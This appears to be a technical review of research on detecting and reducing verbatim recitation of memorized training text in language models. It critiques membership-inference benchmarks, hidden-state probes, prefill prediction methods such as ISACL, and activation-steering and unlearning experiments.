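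In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2025), Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested this kind of shortcut with "blind" classifiers, which read the text but never run the model. The blind classifiers did better than the attacks. Makhija and colleagues cite the paper for the milder claim that membership attacks do only slightly better than blind ones. Their own results also show that WikiMIA can be misleading. With Pythia 1B, MIA-Tuner scored 0.98 on WikiMIA but 0.51 on MIMIR's Wikipedia text, where the dates don't help.

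The dates cause a further problem for Yu and colleagues. Their nine models came out in 2024, so the developers could easily have trained them on Wikipedia pages from 2018 onwards, and many of the supposed non-members may be members. In that case, the detector separates older pages from newer ones that were also in the training data. Older pages have had longer to spread across the web, so they may have appeared in the training data more often, but a detector that picks up this difference isn't detecting membership.

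Their control for subject matter doesn't solve this, because two articles about the same sport can still be from different years. They paired each member with the most similar non-member, and the AUC changed by at most 0.06 in three models. The control did reveal a weakness in another measure, the size of the shift regardless of direction, whose AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.58 in Mistral 7B.

BookMIA doesn't clearly provide an independent check. The shift method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on it, but descriptions of its non-members differ. Yu and colleagues describe them as books held out of a training collection, while Bar-Shalom and colleagues say they are newer books. If they are newer, a detector could again be picking up differences in date rather than memorization, which would also affect LOS-Net's results.

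On MIMIR, the shift method's score fell to between 0.49 and 0.55, which is close to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to MIMIR's members and non-members coming from different collections, which they say hides the membership signal. That is hard to accept, because a classifier on hidden states should easily separate Wikipedia articles, for example, from other text by detecting their source rather than membership. Makhija and colleagues describe both groups as drawn from the same part of the Pile, which fits a chance result much better.

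MIMIR's labels may also not apply to these models. They describe the training data of Pythia and other models trained on the Pile, and the developers of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen have not released their training data. So the collapse doesn't prove that the method fails, but no benchmark free of the date problem supports the WikiMIA scores. Repeating the MIMIR experiment on Pythia would give a clearer answer.

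### From membership to recitation

Even a perfect membership detector would show only whether a text was in the training data, not how much of it the model had memorized. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, by Chen and Shokri, estimates that models have only partly memorized about 90% of their training sequences. It measures partial memorization by counting how many tokens of the continuation someone would have to correct before the model produced the rest. If the training text is "Alice's ID is 123 456 789" and the model continues "Alice's ID is 1" with "23 456 666", one correction is enough, because the model supplies 89 once the first wrong 6 is changed to a 7.

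A membership detector should flag this text, but a strict recitation detector should not. Chen and Shokri also found that the correct token is often among the model's top five or ten choices. By comparing the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model, they recovered some ten-token continuations that needed one or two corrections. This is further evidence that output probabilities contain traces of stored text that don't appear in the generated words.

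Loss and entropy should detect recitation much better than likelihood scores detect membership in the training data. The model predicts most training texts no better than similar unseen ones, so an AUC near 0.5 on membership tests is unsurprising. But to recite 32 tokens under greedy decoding, the model has to rank every one of them first, which usually means high confidence. The weakness of loss and entropy would be false alarms on predictable novel text, which membership benchmarks don't measure.

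Chen, Han and Miyao trained a detector on continuations labelled by whether the model had reproduced them. Its inputs were the last-layer hidden states and output statistics such as entropy. It labelled 77% to 82% of tokens correctly, but it labelled every token correctly in only 5% to 11% of sequences. Because the detector used both kinds of input at once, the result doesn't show what either contributes.

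Haviv and colleagues' idiom test is the closest to a fair comparison on recalled text. Using the earlier layers raised accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points over the final probability alone. This is a modest gain, measured on a single word and against a baseline that used only one number from the output.

Longer passages could give a different result. Prashanth and colleagues found that perplexity barely distinguishes memorized from unmemorized text among heavily duplicated sequences, so internal signals could help there. A direct test would pair extractable passages with novel text that the model generates just as confidently. It would train three classifiers on the same labels, one using the full output distributions, one using hidden states and one using both, and compare them after each generated token. If the combined classifier did no better than the one using output distributions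 alone, a recitation detector would not need internal signals.

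## Can recitation be predicted before the first word is generated?

A detector can predict some recitation before the first word, mainly when the prompt points to a memorized passage. The most direct test is *ISACL*, whose classifier was about 92% accurate for one model. But that figure leaves out 80% of the passages, and the classifier may have learned only which books the model knows well. Recitation that starts in the middle of a long answer is harder to predict because the model hasn't yet generated the words that trigger it.

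### Looking past the next token

A hidden state may contain information about more than the next token. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, measured this in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". Pal and colleagues tried to recover all three words, not just "New", from the hidden state of "in".

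One of their methods works like a tuned lens aimed at a later position. It learns a linear map from the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $T$ to the last-layer hidden state $N$ positions later, then applies the model's output step:

$$\hat{h}^{L}_{T+N} = A\,h^{l}_{T} + b$$

Another method replaces the last token's hidden state in an unrelated prompt with the hidden state of "in" and lets the model continue from there. Pal and colleagues got the best results by training an artificial prompt of ten vectors for each layer to reveal as much as possible about the later tokens.

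On 1,000 test positions from the Pile, the trained prompt recovered later tokens with just over 48% accuracy at its best layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of word pairs. Accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked in the last layer. A detector that predicts further ahead may therefore do better with middle layers.

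The 48% overstates how well the hidden state alone predicts later tokens, because this method also supplies the tokens in between. When it predicts "York", for example, the text already contains "New". The linear maps don't use the tokens in between, and their accuracy at layer 14 was about 25%, only a little better than the word-pair baseline.

Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence. The trained prompt recovered the token after next 26% of the time when GPT-J was less than 30% confident, and 95% of the time when it was more than 90% confident. This could help detect recitation, since models usually recite with high confidence. But a list of consecutive numbers would presumably be just as easy to recover, so high accuracy alone wouldn't distinguish recitation from other predictable text.

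Pal and colleagues tested only GPT-J, looked no more than four tokens ahead, and used only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly. They also didn't separate memorized text from other text, although GPT-J was trained on the Pile.

A detector can warn of recitation by predicting that the model will recite, without predicting the exact words. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that use the prompt's hidden states to predict a property of the whole response, such as its length. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used similar probes to give early warning that a model would refuse a question or ignore a required format. Recitation may also be predictable this way.

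*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer probes on all the hidden states of a prefix, using text from an artificial grammar, but the results about long-range planning were inconclusive.

### What the prefix sets off

*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* examined how much of a memorized suffix depends on the prefix. The researchers continued training Pythia from the same checkpoint twice, once on ordinary data and once with new sequences inserted at regular intervals. The first model is a control because it is nearly identical to the second but was never trained on the inserted text.

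They then gave the second model a prefix that makes it recite. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state of one prefix token with a hidden state from random text, and checked whether the model still produced the memorized token at step $t$ of the suffix. If $p_l$ is the share of replacements at location $l$ after which the token survives, the token's dependence on the prefix is

$$d_t = 1 - \min_l p_l$$

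(The paper writes a maximum here, but its statement that $d_1$ always equals 1 only makes sense with a minimum.) A token scores near 1 if replacing some hidden state in the prefix nearly always changes the token, and near 0 if no single replacement matters.

Some memorized tokens depended on the prefix, mostly through hidden states in the middle layers. Others depended on nearby words in the suffix, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. The share that depended on the prefix fell later in the suffix. The study concludes that no hidden state in the prefix encodes the whole memorized sequence.

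This limits what a prefill detector can predict. It may find signs that the model is about to produce the first memorized words, but the length of the recitation depends partly on hidden states that the model hasn't computed yet.

A second experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers copied hidden states from the model that had memorized the text into the control model. The control could then produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. The information in the prefix evidently works more like a cue for the suffix than a stored copy of it.

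The model can produce many of the remaining tokens through ordinary language modelling. The control model, which had never seen the 120 memorized sequences, correctly predicted about 25% of roughly 2,000 tokens from them. The share is probably higher for normal prose, because some of the sequences were shuffled text with little structure to predict.

Recitation doesn't need specially trained attention heads either. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the researchers froze the attention heads and inserted each sequence once every 10,000 training examples. The model still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when all its weights could change. With one insertion every 50,000 examples, it could not memorize a sequence with its heads frozen. A detector that looks only for unusual attention during prefill might therefore miss some recitations. However, frozen heads can still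 produce different attention weights when they receive different hidden states.

Small changes to a prompt can determine whether a model recites memorized text. Pythia 6.9B knows the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which introduces Mr and Mrs Dursley of number four, Privet Drive. When the researchers changed the surname to Weasley and wrote "residing at four Privet Drive", the model continued with the memorized text. When they used the new surname with "of number four, Privet Drive", it wrote that the couple were expecting their first child. Such pairs would be a hard test for a prefill detector because the prompts are nearly identical in wording and meaning but lead to different outcomes.

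### How *ISACL* defines a leak

*ISACL*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in November 2025, tries to predict from prefill alone whether a model will copy a book. Its passages come from 20 listed titles, including *1984*, *Dune* and *The Da Vinci Code*. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model a passage $x$ from a book, let it write a continuation $y$, and compare this with the true next passage $t$.
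2. Label the continuations most similar to the book as leaks and the least similar as safe, and discard the rest.
3. Take the last-layer hidden states of the prompt during prefill and average them over all its tokens.
4. Train a small neural network to predict the label from this average.

The similarity score is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If LCS is the length of that sequence, then

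$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{|t|}, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the book has "the cat sat on the mat" and the model writes "the dog slept on the sofa". The two share "the ... on the", so all three ROUGE-L scores are 0.5, though the model isn't copying. Longer unrelated passages also share many common words, so a moderate score is poor evidence of recitation.

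The labels are also relative. In the strictest version, the 10% of continuations with the highest ROUGE-L scores count as leaks and the 10% with the lowest count as safe, whatever those scores are. The paper doesn't give the scores at these cutoffs or the number of word-for-word continuations. For a model that rarely recites, some of the "leaks" may only resemble the book.

This could explain why the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the best results. The paper attributes the model's higher accuracy to richer hidden states. But the model probably also recites more of these books, which would put more true recitations in the top group and make the two groups easier to tell apart. Cooper and colleagues found that it has memorized much of *The Da Vinci Code*.

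### The effect of leaving out the middle

The accuracy drops as *ISACL* keeps more of the data. These are the results without retrieval, an optional extra step:

| Model | Top and bottom 10% | Top and bottom 20% | Top and bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 78.1% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 91.8% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 98.0% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
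| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 91.8% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

The 10% version discards 80% of the passages, and the 30% version discards 40%. Stoehr and colleagues similarly left out the passages with middling scores, but a detector in use can't do this because nobody knows a continuation's ROUGE-L score until the model has written it.

We can estimate the effect for Llama 3.1 8B. The 30% version has three times as many passages as the 10% version. If the classifier still got 91.5% of the most extreme passages right, its 73.7% average means it got only about 65% of the added ones right. If it did no better than guessing on the remaining 40% of passages, its accuracy over all passages would be about 64%.

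The drop is too large to be noise alone. For this model, the printed accuracies and F1 scores are consistent with test sets of 118 passages at 10% and 354 at 30%, which give 95% intervals of roughly 85% to 95% and 69% to 78%.

Accuracy also varied with the prompt. In another experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, the accuracy at 30% was 85.2% with one prompt, 67.6% with a second and 62.5% with a third. All three said that the passage came from a famous work and asked the model to continue it. Ordinary users phrase their requests in many more ways, and most don't ask a model to continue a novel.

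### Does the classifier recognise the book?

*ISACL* splits the data at random and mentions no separation by title, so the same books almost certainly appear in both the training and test sets. Its list of books includes both *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the British and American editions of the same novel, so nearly identical passages could end up in both sets.

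This matters because models memorise some books much better than others. If most of the leaks come from *Harry Potter* and most of the safe passages from a less widely copied novel, the classifier can do well by recognising names and style, without detecting anything about whether the model will recite a particular passage.

The researchers argue that the perfect score for Llama 3.1 70B isn't due to overfitting, because they got it again when they repeated the random split. But each new split would mix the same books across the training and test sets, so repeating it doesn't address the problem. Better checks would be to hold out whole books or to compare against a baseline classifier that received only the title.

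Two other results are consistent with a classifier that detects the book. In Llama 3.1 8B, early and middle layers worked about as well as the last one. Rupa and Andy found that early layers can separate texts by wording alone, even in a network with random weights. If the prediction depended on recall, it would more likely improve with depth, as it did in the 70B model.

With Llama 3.1 70B at 30%, the average hidden state over all prompt tokens gave an accuracy of 93.2% in this experiment, while the hidden state of the last token alone gave 63.0%. This may be surprising, since the last token's hidden state produces the first new word. An average over the whole passage is better suited to identifying its subject and style, but it could also contain real signs of memorization from several parts of the passage, so we can't tell from this comparison why it did better. The last token also did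 poorly in *IntroLM* (2026), where the task was to judge the complexity of a prompt.

### Looking up the true continuation

In the optional retrieval step, the system searches a database for the passage that followed the prompt in the book. It converts this passage into a vector and gives the vector to the classifier along with the model's hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.4% at 10%, or one more correct passage out of 118. At 30%, it rose from 73.7% to 77.1%, or 12 more out of 354.

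These gains depend on an ideal database that contains the exact pairs of prompts and continuations from the experiment, so the search always finds the right passage. A real prompt might come from a book that isn't in the database, or start in the middle of a stored passage. A system that already has the true continuation could also compare it directly with the model's output as the text appears.

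### What the time saving means

For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier took 0.056 seconds per passage. Generating the continuation and comparing it with the book took 0.432 seconds, nearly eight times as long. Retrieval added about 0.003 seconds.

Checking the output takes longer mostly because the system must first generate the text, which it has to do anyway if the answer is safe. The comparison itself takes very little time. The prefill check therefore saves computing only when it stops a response. Its main advantage is that it can act before the user sees any copied text, although a system could also do this by checking the output before showing it.

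### Paraphrased stories

*ISACL* also tested non-literal copying, where the model reuses a book's characters or events in different words. The classifier did about as well as random guessing. With Llama 3.1 70B and the top and bottom 30%, its accuracy was 53.3%, 46.7% and 51.1% with three prompts. Adding reference information about characters raised this to 56.7% to 63.3%, and adding information about events gave 52.2% to 55.6%.

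The paper suggests that paraphrases are harder because their wording and structure differ from the original. Output length may also matter, because these prompts asked for an original story of about 500 words, and the model could choose many of its characters and events long after prefill. The data set was also smaller, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### A weak opponent

The only competing predictor in the paper is the language model itself, prompted to judge whether the next sentence could closely resemble an existing literary work. It must answer with a single label and no reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, this judge was right 52.1% of the time at 10% and 50.2% at 30%.

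Beating this judge doesn't show that hidden states are especially informative. The classifier was trained on labelled examples, while the judge was given none and wasn't told that a "leak" meant a ROUGE-L score in the top 10%. Since every passage came from a well-known book, "possible leakage" would be a reasonable answer each time.

Models are also poor at predicting properties of their own longer outputs. *Looking Inward* (2024) asked them to predict, for example, the main character's name or the number of words, and most did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The paper suggests that the task would require a model to simulate too many tokens in one pass.

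A stronger comparison would use the model's loss on the prompt, which is available from the same prefill. A model that predicts the prompt unusually well has probably memorized the book. Chen, Han and Miyao found lower entropy in the prompts of memorized sentences, so a simple output score might help predict recitation. A classifier that uses only the prompt's words would be another useful baseline.

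### Recitation that starts halfway through

All of these tests place the start of the memorized passage in the prompt. Suppose instead that a user asks for a short program, and the model writes 300 tokens of new code before adding the MIT licence. The prompt doesn't contain the words "Permission is hereby granted", so the hidden states during prefill can't reflect a memorized prefix. They might still indicate that the model tends to end programs with a licence.

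The missing prefix matters because recall depends strongly on the words just before the recited text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) reports that even when Llama models were trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides, verbatim recall depended mainly on the text before the gap, and the text after it was not enough. In the licence example, the model writes the text that precedes the recitation itself, and it does so after the prefill check has finished.

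Prediction also gets harder as the output gets longer, according to *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. That study concerned other behaviours, but the same is probably true of recitation, because a long answer contains many choices of wording, any of which could lead the model into or away from a memorized passage.

Sampling tokens instead of decoding greedily puts a further limit on prefill detectors, because even a perfect one can't tell which runs will recite. Suppose a prompt leads to recitation in one run out of five. The hidden states at the end of prefill are the same in all five runs, so the detector gives them all the same score. At best it can estimate a 20% risk, and the system must then either block all five answers, four of them harmless, or let the recitation through.

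Some signs of recitation appear only during decoding. In extraction runs on Llama 2 70B, Ko, Billa and colleagues (*Retracing the Past*, 2025) found that output entropy rose and stayed high just before memorized spans, whereas it falls within memorized text. They don't claim that high entropy is enough to cause recitation.

A system could repeat its check during decoding, since each new token has its own hidden states. In the licence example, the context would then include the words "Permission is hereby granted", and the detector would need to predict only a few tokens ahead. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites an encouraging result from reasoning models, where probes on a partial response identified the final answer well before it appeared in the text. This may not carry over to recitation, because a model works towards its final answer throughout the response,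 while a recitation may begin with a single unplanned phrase.

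## Does changing the detected signal stop the recitation?

Changing the signal that a probe detects stops recitation in some experiments but not in others. Slonski edited many layers at once and raised a model's loss on memorized text to its level on other text. Rupa and Andy removed a probe's direction at a single layer, and the model kept reciting. Most of the edits that worked were tuned to change the output, so their success is only weak evidence that the detected signal produces the text.

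### Cause or by-product

A direction in the hidden state could help produce the recited words, or it could be a by-product of whatever does. Slonski compares the problem to wheel tracks on a dirt road. The tracks show that a car has passed, but raking them away doesn't change whether it did. A probe's accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, because it depends only on how well the direction separates memorized text from other text.

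An experimenter can test this by removing the direction while the model runs. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited hidden state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

For example, let $h = (4, 2)$ and $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $h\cdot\hat{w} = 2.4 + 1.6 = 4$, and subtracting $4\hat{w} = (2.4, 3.2)$ from $h$ leaves $h' = (1.6, -1.2)$. The new vector has no component along $\hat{w}$, since $h'\cdot\hat{w} = 0.96 - 0.96 = 0$. After this edit, the probe gives every token the same score, $\sigma(b)$. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) calls the edit directional ablation. The main alternative is activation addition, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden state.

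If the model stops reciting after the edit, the direction may have been contributing to the recitation, or the edit may have damaged the model in general. The experimenter has to check that the model still handles other text normally and that editing a random direction doesn't have the same effect. If the model keeps reciting, the direction may be a by-product of recitation, or the same information may also lie along other directions or be computed again in later layers.

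### A squared projection at many layers

Slonski used a modified formula on Pythia 1B:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat{w})^2\,\hat{w}$$

Squaring concentrates the edit on tokens with a strong signal. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a token whose component along $\hat{w}$ is 1 loses 10% of it, while a token with a component of 4 loses 40%. A component of 10 becomes 0 and a component of 20 becomes −20, so for strong signals the edit can go well beyond removing the direction. The edit also makes negative components more negative, because the squared term it subtracts is positive. It therefore pushes tokens towards the non-memorized side of the probe.

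The strength $\alpha$ could differ for each layer and type of activation. Slonski set these values with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best settings found so far. The goal was to raise the loss on memorized text to the level of other text without changing the loss on the other text.

The edit achieved both aims almost completely on Slonski's curated set. Beforehand, the model gave "nation" a probability of nearly 100% after Martin Luther King's "one day live in a". Afterwards, its top choices were "house" (22%), "place" (11%), "world" (6%), "home" (5%) and "city" (4%). "Nation" therefore had at most 4%, so the loss on that word was at least 3.2. The new choices are grammatical and fit the sentence, so the edit hadn't simply broken the model.

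Slonski concludes that the probe's features help cause recitation. The result is encouraging, but the search optimized the same quantity that the experiment then measured, and Slonski doesn't say whether the search and the experiment used the same passages. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with random directions tuned in the same way.

Part of the effect could also come from the edit making the model less confident in general, which would raise the loss mainly on the memorized speeches. A numbered list would be a useful control here too.

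A similar edit for repetition raised the loss on repeated text from nearly zero to about 3, but it also raised the loss on text labelled as non-repeated. Slonski attributes the second increase to names and common expressions, which recur in normal writing. The effect of such edits on ordinary text therefore needs careful checking.

### Would any direction do?

A strong enough push in an arbitrary direction can also stop recitation. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, tested this on a nine-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2 with assistant training. They took their directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation vector down into a few active features from a very large set, each with its own direction. They added one feature at a time:

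$$h' = h + \alpha\,\beta\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha$ is the highest activation observed for it, and $\beta$ is the steering strength. Each of 100 runs used a random layer (9, 20 or 31), a random feature from the about 131,000 in that layer, and a random strength from −100 to 100.

Suri and colleagues asked the model for the first lines of 40 well-known novels. They scored the answers by the share of the true opening that they matched in order, which is equivalent to ROUGE-L recall. The score dropped considerably in all three layers once the intervention strength passed 50 in either direction. They found no feature specific to memorization, and suggest that any large enough disturbance interferes with recall.

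A low recitation score isn't enough, because a model can avoid reciting a book and still give a useless answer. When the researchers asked for the opening of *Harry Potter* and strengthened a feature for cats, the model started discussing the phrase "meow". When they strengthened a feature for distressing situations, it produced strings of repeated words.

To measure the damage, they also asked the model to paraphrase news sentences. BERTScore and METEOR compare its answers with reference sentences, and higher is better for both. The perplexity column gives the average ratio to the unsteered model:

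| Steered layer | Perplexity ratio | BERTScore | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 59.42 | 33.61 |
| 9 | 2.17 | 42.18 | 13.94 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 46.04 | 17.63 |
| 31 | 1.79 | 50.29 | 21.93 |

The abstract calls the loss of performance minimal, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The averages also include runs at strengths below 50, which did little to stop recitation, so the loss at effective strengths is presumably larger. Results for late layers were better on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Steering layer 31 left scores near normal, while strong steering of early layers brought some scores close to zero.

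Suri and colleagues chose the features for this method at random and plotted the reduction in memorization without giving a percentage. The survey by Xiong and colleagues instead describes the features as linked to memorized passages and gives a reduction of up to 60%. Suri and colleagues' experiment is more useful as a control for other steering methods. A probe's direction should stop more recitation than a random direction that does the same damage to other text. Slonski's edit looks better by that standard because it hardly affected other text, but the two studies used different models and measures.

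### Removing the direction at one layer

Rupa and Andy applied the plain projection to Pythia 70M at layer 4, where their leave-one-out protocol had found the largest memorization gap, and measured the gap again at every layer. They also measured the average log-probability the model gave to tokens in the seven memorized passages and in other text.

The gap fell from +0.643 to +0.161 at layer 4, and from +0.323 to +0.193 on average over all six layers. The first three layers come before the edit and can't have changed, so the gaps at layers 5 and 6 must have fallen by a combined 0.30 or so. The gap partly persisted at layer 5 and partly recovered by layer 6. Later layers evidently rebuild some of the signal from information the projection left in place.

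The log-probability of the memorized passages fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms), so the geometric mean probability of the correct tokens fell by 5% to 11%. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction their probe detects is separate from whatever produces the recitation.

The effect was small but probably not zero. Other text lost only 0.025 nats per token, so the memorized passages lost two to five times as much. Small losses add up over a long passage, and at 0.116 nats per token, the chance of sampling a particular 32-token continuation falls by a factor of about 41. Greedy decoding may not change, since each token only has to remain the top choice. Counting exactly recited passages would have measured recitation more directly than average log-probability did, or than loss did in Slonski's experiment.

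### When the output changes but the probe still responds

The reverse can happen as well. A model may stop reciting while a probe continues to classify its hidden states as memorized. Rupa and Andy found this with several unlearning methods, which train a model to stop producing chosen text. On Pythia 70M, they tested:

- gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the text directly
- NPO, a more stable alternative to gradient ascent
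- RMU, which redirects the model's internal representations
- IDK, which trains the model to refuse

| Method | Fall in log-probability of memorized text (nats per token) | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 | 0.929 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.22 | 10,199 | 0.929 |
| NPO | 18.99 | 491 | 0.929 |
| RMU | 0.02 | 285 | 0.857 |
| IDK | 1.05 | 241 | 0.929 |

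Gradient ascent ruined the model, yet the probe's accuracy stayed at 0.929. The probe evidently doesn't measure whether the model can still recite.

It is less clear that the probe detects stored text. Accuracies of 0.929 and 0.857 would correspond to 13 and 12 correct answers out of 14, which fits a test on seven memorized passages and seven controls. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels, the best of five layers reached 0.929 in about 5% of cases. Comparing one layer's result with the best of five is a strict test, but 14 texts still can't establish much. Networks with random weights also have a positive gap on these passages, so differences in wording could explain part of the remaining accuracy.

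A toy experiment provides a better control. Rupa and Andy trained a small transformer to complete nine prefixes with fixed secrets, alongside nine control prefixes. They then trained it to imitate a teacher network, which had been trained on the same 18 prefixes with a new random continuation each time and so had no fixed secret to memorize. The lowest probability of any secret fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, with almost no change in perplexity on other text. Although the two networks then behaved alike, a probe still reached 0.922 accuracy on the retrained model, compared with 0.661 at the teacher's best layer, so the retrained model had kept a trace of its earlier training.

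MEMIT, which edits the weights that store an association, gave a similar result. The lowest probability of any secret fell to 0.000084, and the probe's accuracy remained 1.000. A detector could therefore flag text that a model has stored but does not produce. That may help someone check a claim that text was deleted, but it is a false alarm for a system that blocks recitation.

Relearning tests are consistent with incomplete deletion. After an edit to the value matrices of selected heads in a related toy model, one training step on the secret restored it, while 50 steps on background text did not. Rupa and Andy take the quick return as a sign that the secret was still in the model after the edit. However, they don't report how fast a model that had never seen the secret would learn it, so some of the speed may reflect how easily a small model learns a short string.

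### Explaining the different results

A 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues helps to explain the disagreement, because it reduces recitation with an edit at only one layer:

| | Slonski | Rupa and Andy | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia 1B | Pythia 70M | Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Place of the edit | Many layers | Layer 4 | Layer 18 |
| Direction of the edit | The probe's | The probe's | Separate from the probe's |
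| Size of the edit | Squared, with tuned strengths | Exactly the projection | Depends on the probe's response above a threshold |
| Effect on memorized text | Loss rises to the level of other text | Log-probability falls by at most 0.116 nats per token | Exact recitation falls to about 7% |
| Effect on other text | Loss almost unchanged | Log-probability falls by 0.025 nats per token | Perplexity rises by 30–50% |

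A model is less able to rebuild the signal when many layers are edited. This probably explains some of the difference, since Rupa and Andy saw the signal partly return within two layers. But Zhang and colleagues showed that editing one layer can be enough if the edit changes the right direction.

Their method uses one direction, $u$, to detect the signal and another, $v$, to change the output. In its basic form, the edit is

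$$h_t' = h_t - \beta\,(u\cdot h_t)\,v \quad \text{if } |u\cdot h_t| > \epsilon$$

and tokens below the threshold $\epsilon$ stay as they are. (The Pythia runs used a one-sided version that subtracts the threshold from the response.) Suppose $h = (4, 2)$, $u = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The response is 4, so the edit subtracts 2 from the second entry and gives $(4, 0)$. A probe along $u$ has the same response as before, even though the model's output may be completely different.

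Let $g_t$ be the gradient that shows how the log-likelihood of the memorized tokens changes with the hidden state. For a small edit without the threshold, the log-likelihood changes by approximately

$$-\beta\sum_t (u\cdot h_t)(v\cdot g_t)$$

Zhang and colleagues choose $u$ and $v$ together to make this reduction as large as possible. A plain projection is the special case in which $\beta = 1$ and both directions equal the probe's $\hat{w}$. Training a probe makes $\hat{w}\cdot h_t$ differ between memorized and other text but does nothing to make $\hat{w}\cdot g_t$ large. If $\hat{w}$ is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, removing $\hat{w}$ will barely affect the output, however accurate the probe is. This could explain Rupa and Andy's result without any rebuilding.

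The quality of the probe may also matter. Slonski trained on two million tokens, while Rupa and Andy trained each leave-one-out probe on six memorized passages and six controls, each with 24 different openings. That gives 288 hidden states with 512 entries each, so many different directions would separate the training examples perfectly. The fitted direction may include only part of a signal that does help produce the text.

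The squared formula and tuned strengths are another likely explanation. Slonski's edit can push a token far to the opposite side of the probe, whereas the plain projection always stops at zero. The genetic search could also have found settings that damage recall for reasons unrelated to the signal.

In another test on Pythia 70M, Rupa and Andy removed four probe directions across layers 4 to 6, which lowered the targeted probe's accuracy to 0.48. They don't report how much the model still recited, a measurement that would have helped separate some of these explanations. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by an average of only +0.19 percentage points, but the unedited model was already close to chance on three of them, so it had almost no ability to lose there. It scored 26.6% on HellaSwag, a four-choice test, and about 52% on two tests with two choices.

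Tests of LEACE, an older method, also suggest that removing a readable signal is often not enough to stop recitation. LEACE removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect a given property. Zhang and colleagues applied it to small models that had memorized planted sequences. In one set of language models, recitation fell from 17.6% to 13.2%, and in another it stayed at 100%. In small arithmetic models it fell to zero, but accuracy on other problems dropped from about 97% to between 74% and 78%.

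### How well the separate directions work

On Pythia 2.8B, Zhang and colleagues reduced exact recitation of 40-token suffixes from 52.9% of their test passages to 6.9%. On Pythia 6.9B, it fell from 89.3% to 7.0%. But perplexity on other text rose from 21.75 to 28.26 on the smaller model and from 19.46 to 29.15 on the larger one. As with head pruning, exact-match counts may exaggerate the drop in recitation.

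On the larger model, a method that prunes neurons left 30.3% of the passages extractable but lowered perplexity to 18.34. Whether the separate directions are better therefore depends on how much damage to other text is acceptable.

The number of training copies may also matter. Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights on invented personal records. When the model had seen the records three times, the edit reduced full reproduction from 77% to 1%. When it had seen them eight times, an edit of the same nominal strength reduced full reproduction only from 100% to 84%. However, the edit was probably also more disruptive in the first case, where the measure of the model's usefulness fell from 0.61 to 0.22, compared with 0.60 to 0.47 in the second.

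These results show that a probe can help decide when to edit. They leave open whether the signal it detects causes recitation, because Zhang and colleagues chose the direction of the edit for its effect on the output.

### Training against the probe

Rupa and Andy also developed a way to train a model against the probe, called probe-geometry alignment. For each memorized passage and its control, it compares the two hidden states along the probe's direction and penalizes the squared difference:

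$$\text{penalty} = \big(\hat{w}_d\cdot(h_d^{\text{memorized}} - h_d^{\text{control}})\big)^2$$

The full training objective averages this penalty over passages and selected layers $d$, and adds the usual loss on other text to preserve the model's abilities. On Pythia 70M, the researchers refitted the probe every 25 steps because its direction shifts as the model changes.

The log-probability of the memorized passages fell by 3.25 nats per token, so the average probability of a correct token dropped to about 1/26 of its earlier value. Perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 215.5. Rupa and Andy also trained models to reduce the whole difference between the hidden states. This suppressed the passages more, by 4.27 to 5.58 nats, but did much more damage. Its best setting gave 9 nats of suppression for each nat lost on other text, compared with 59 for the probe-based method. The probe-based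 figure was 27 with a different set of other text, so the size of that method's real advantage is uncertain.

The method was less efficient on Mistral-7B. It lowered the log-probability of the memorized passages by 2.63 nats per token, but it also lowered that of other text by 0.72 nats per token, which roughly doubles perplexity on that text.

Training against the direction works much better than removing it because training changes the model's weights, which can affect recall in ways unrelated to the probe's direction. The signal was still present after training but had reversed, since a new probe at the last layer of the trained Pythia model got every answer wrong.

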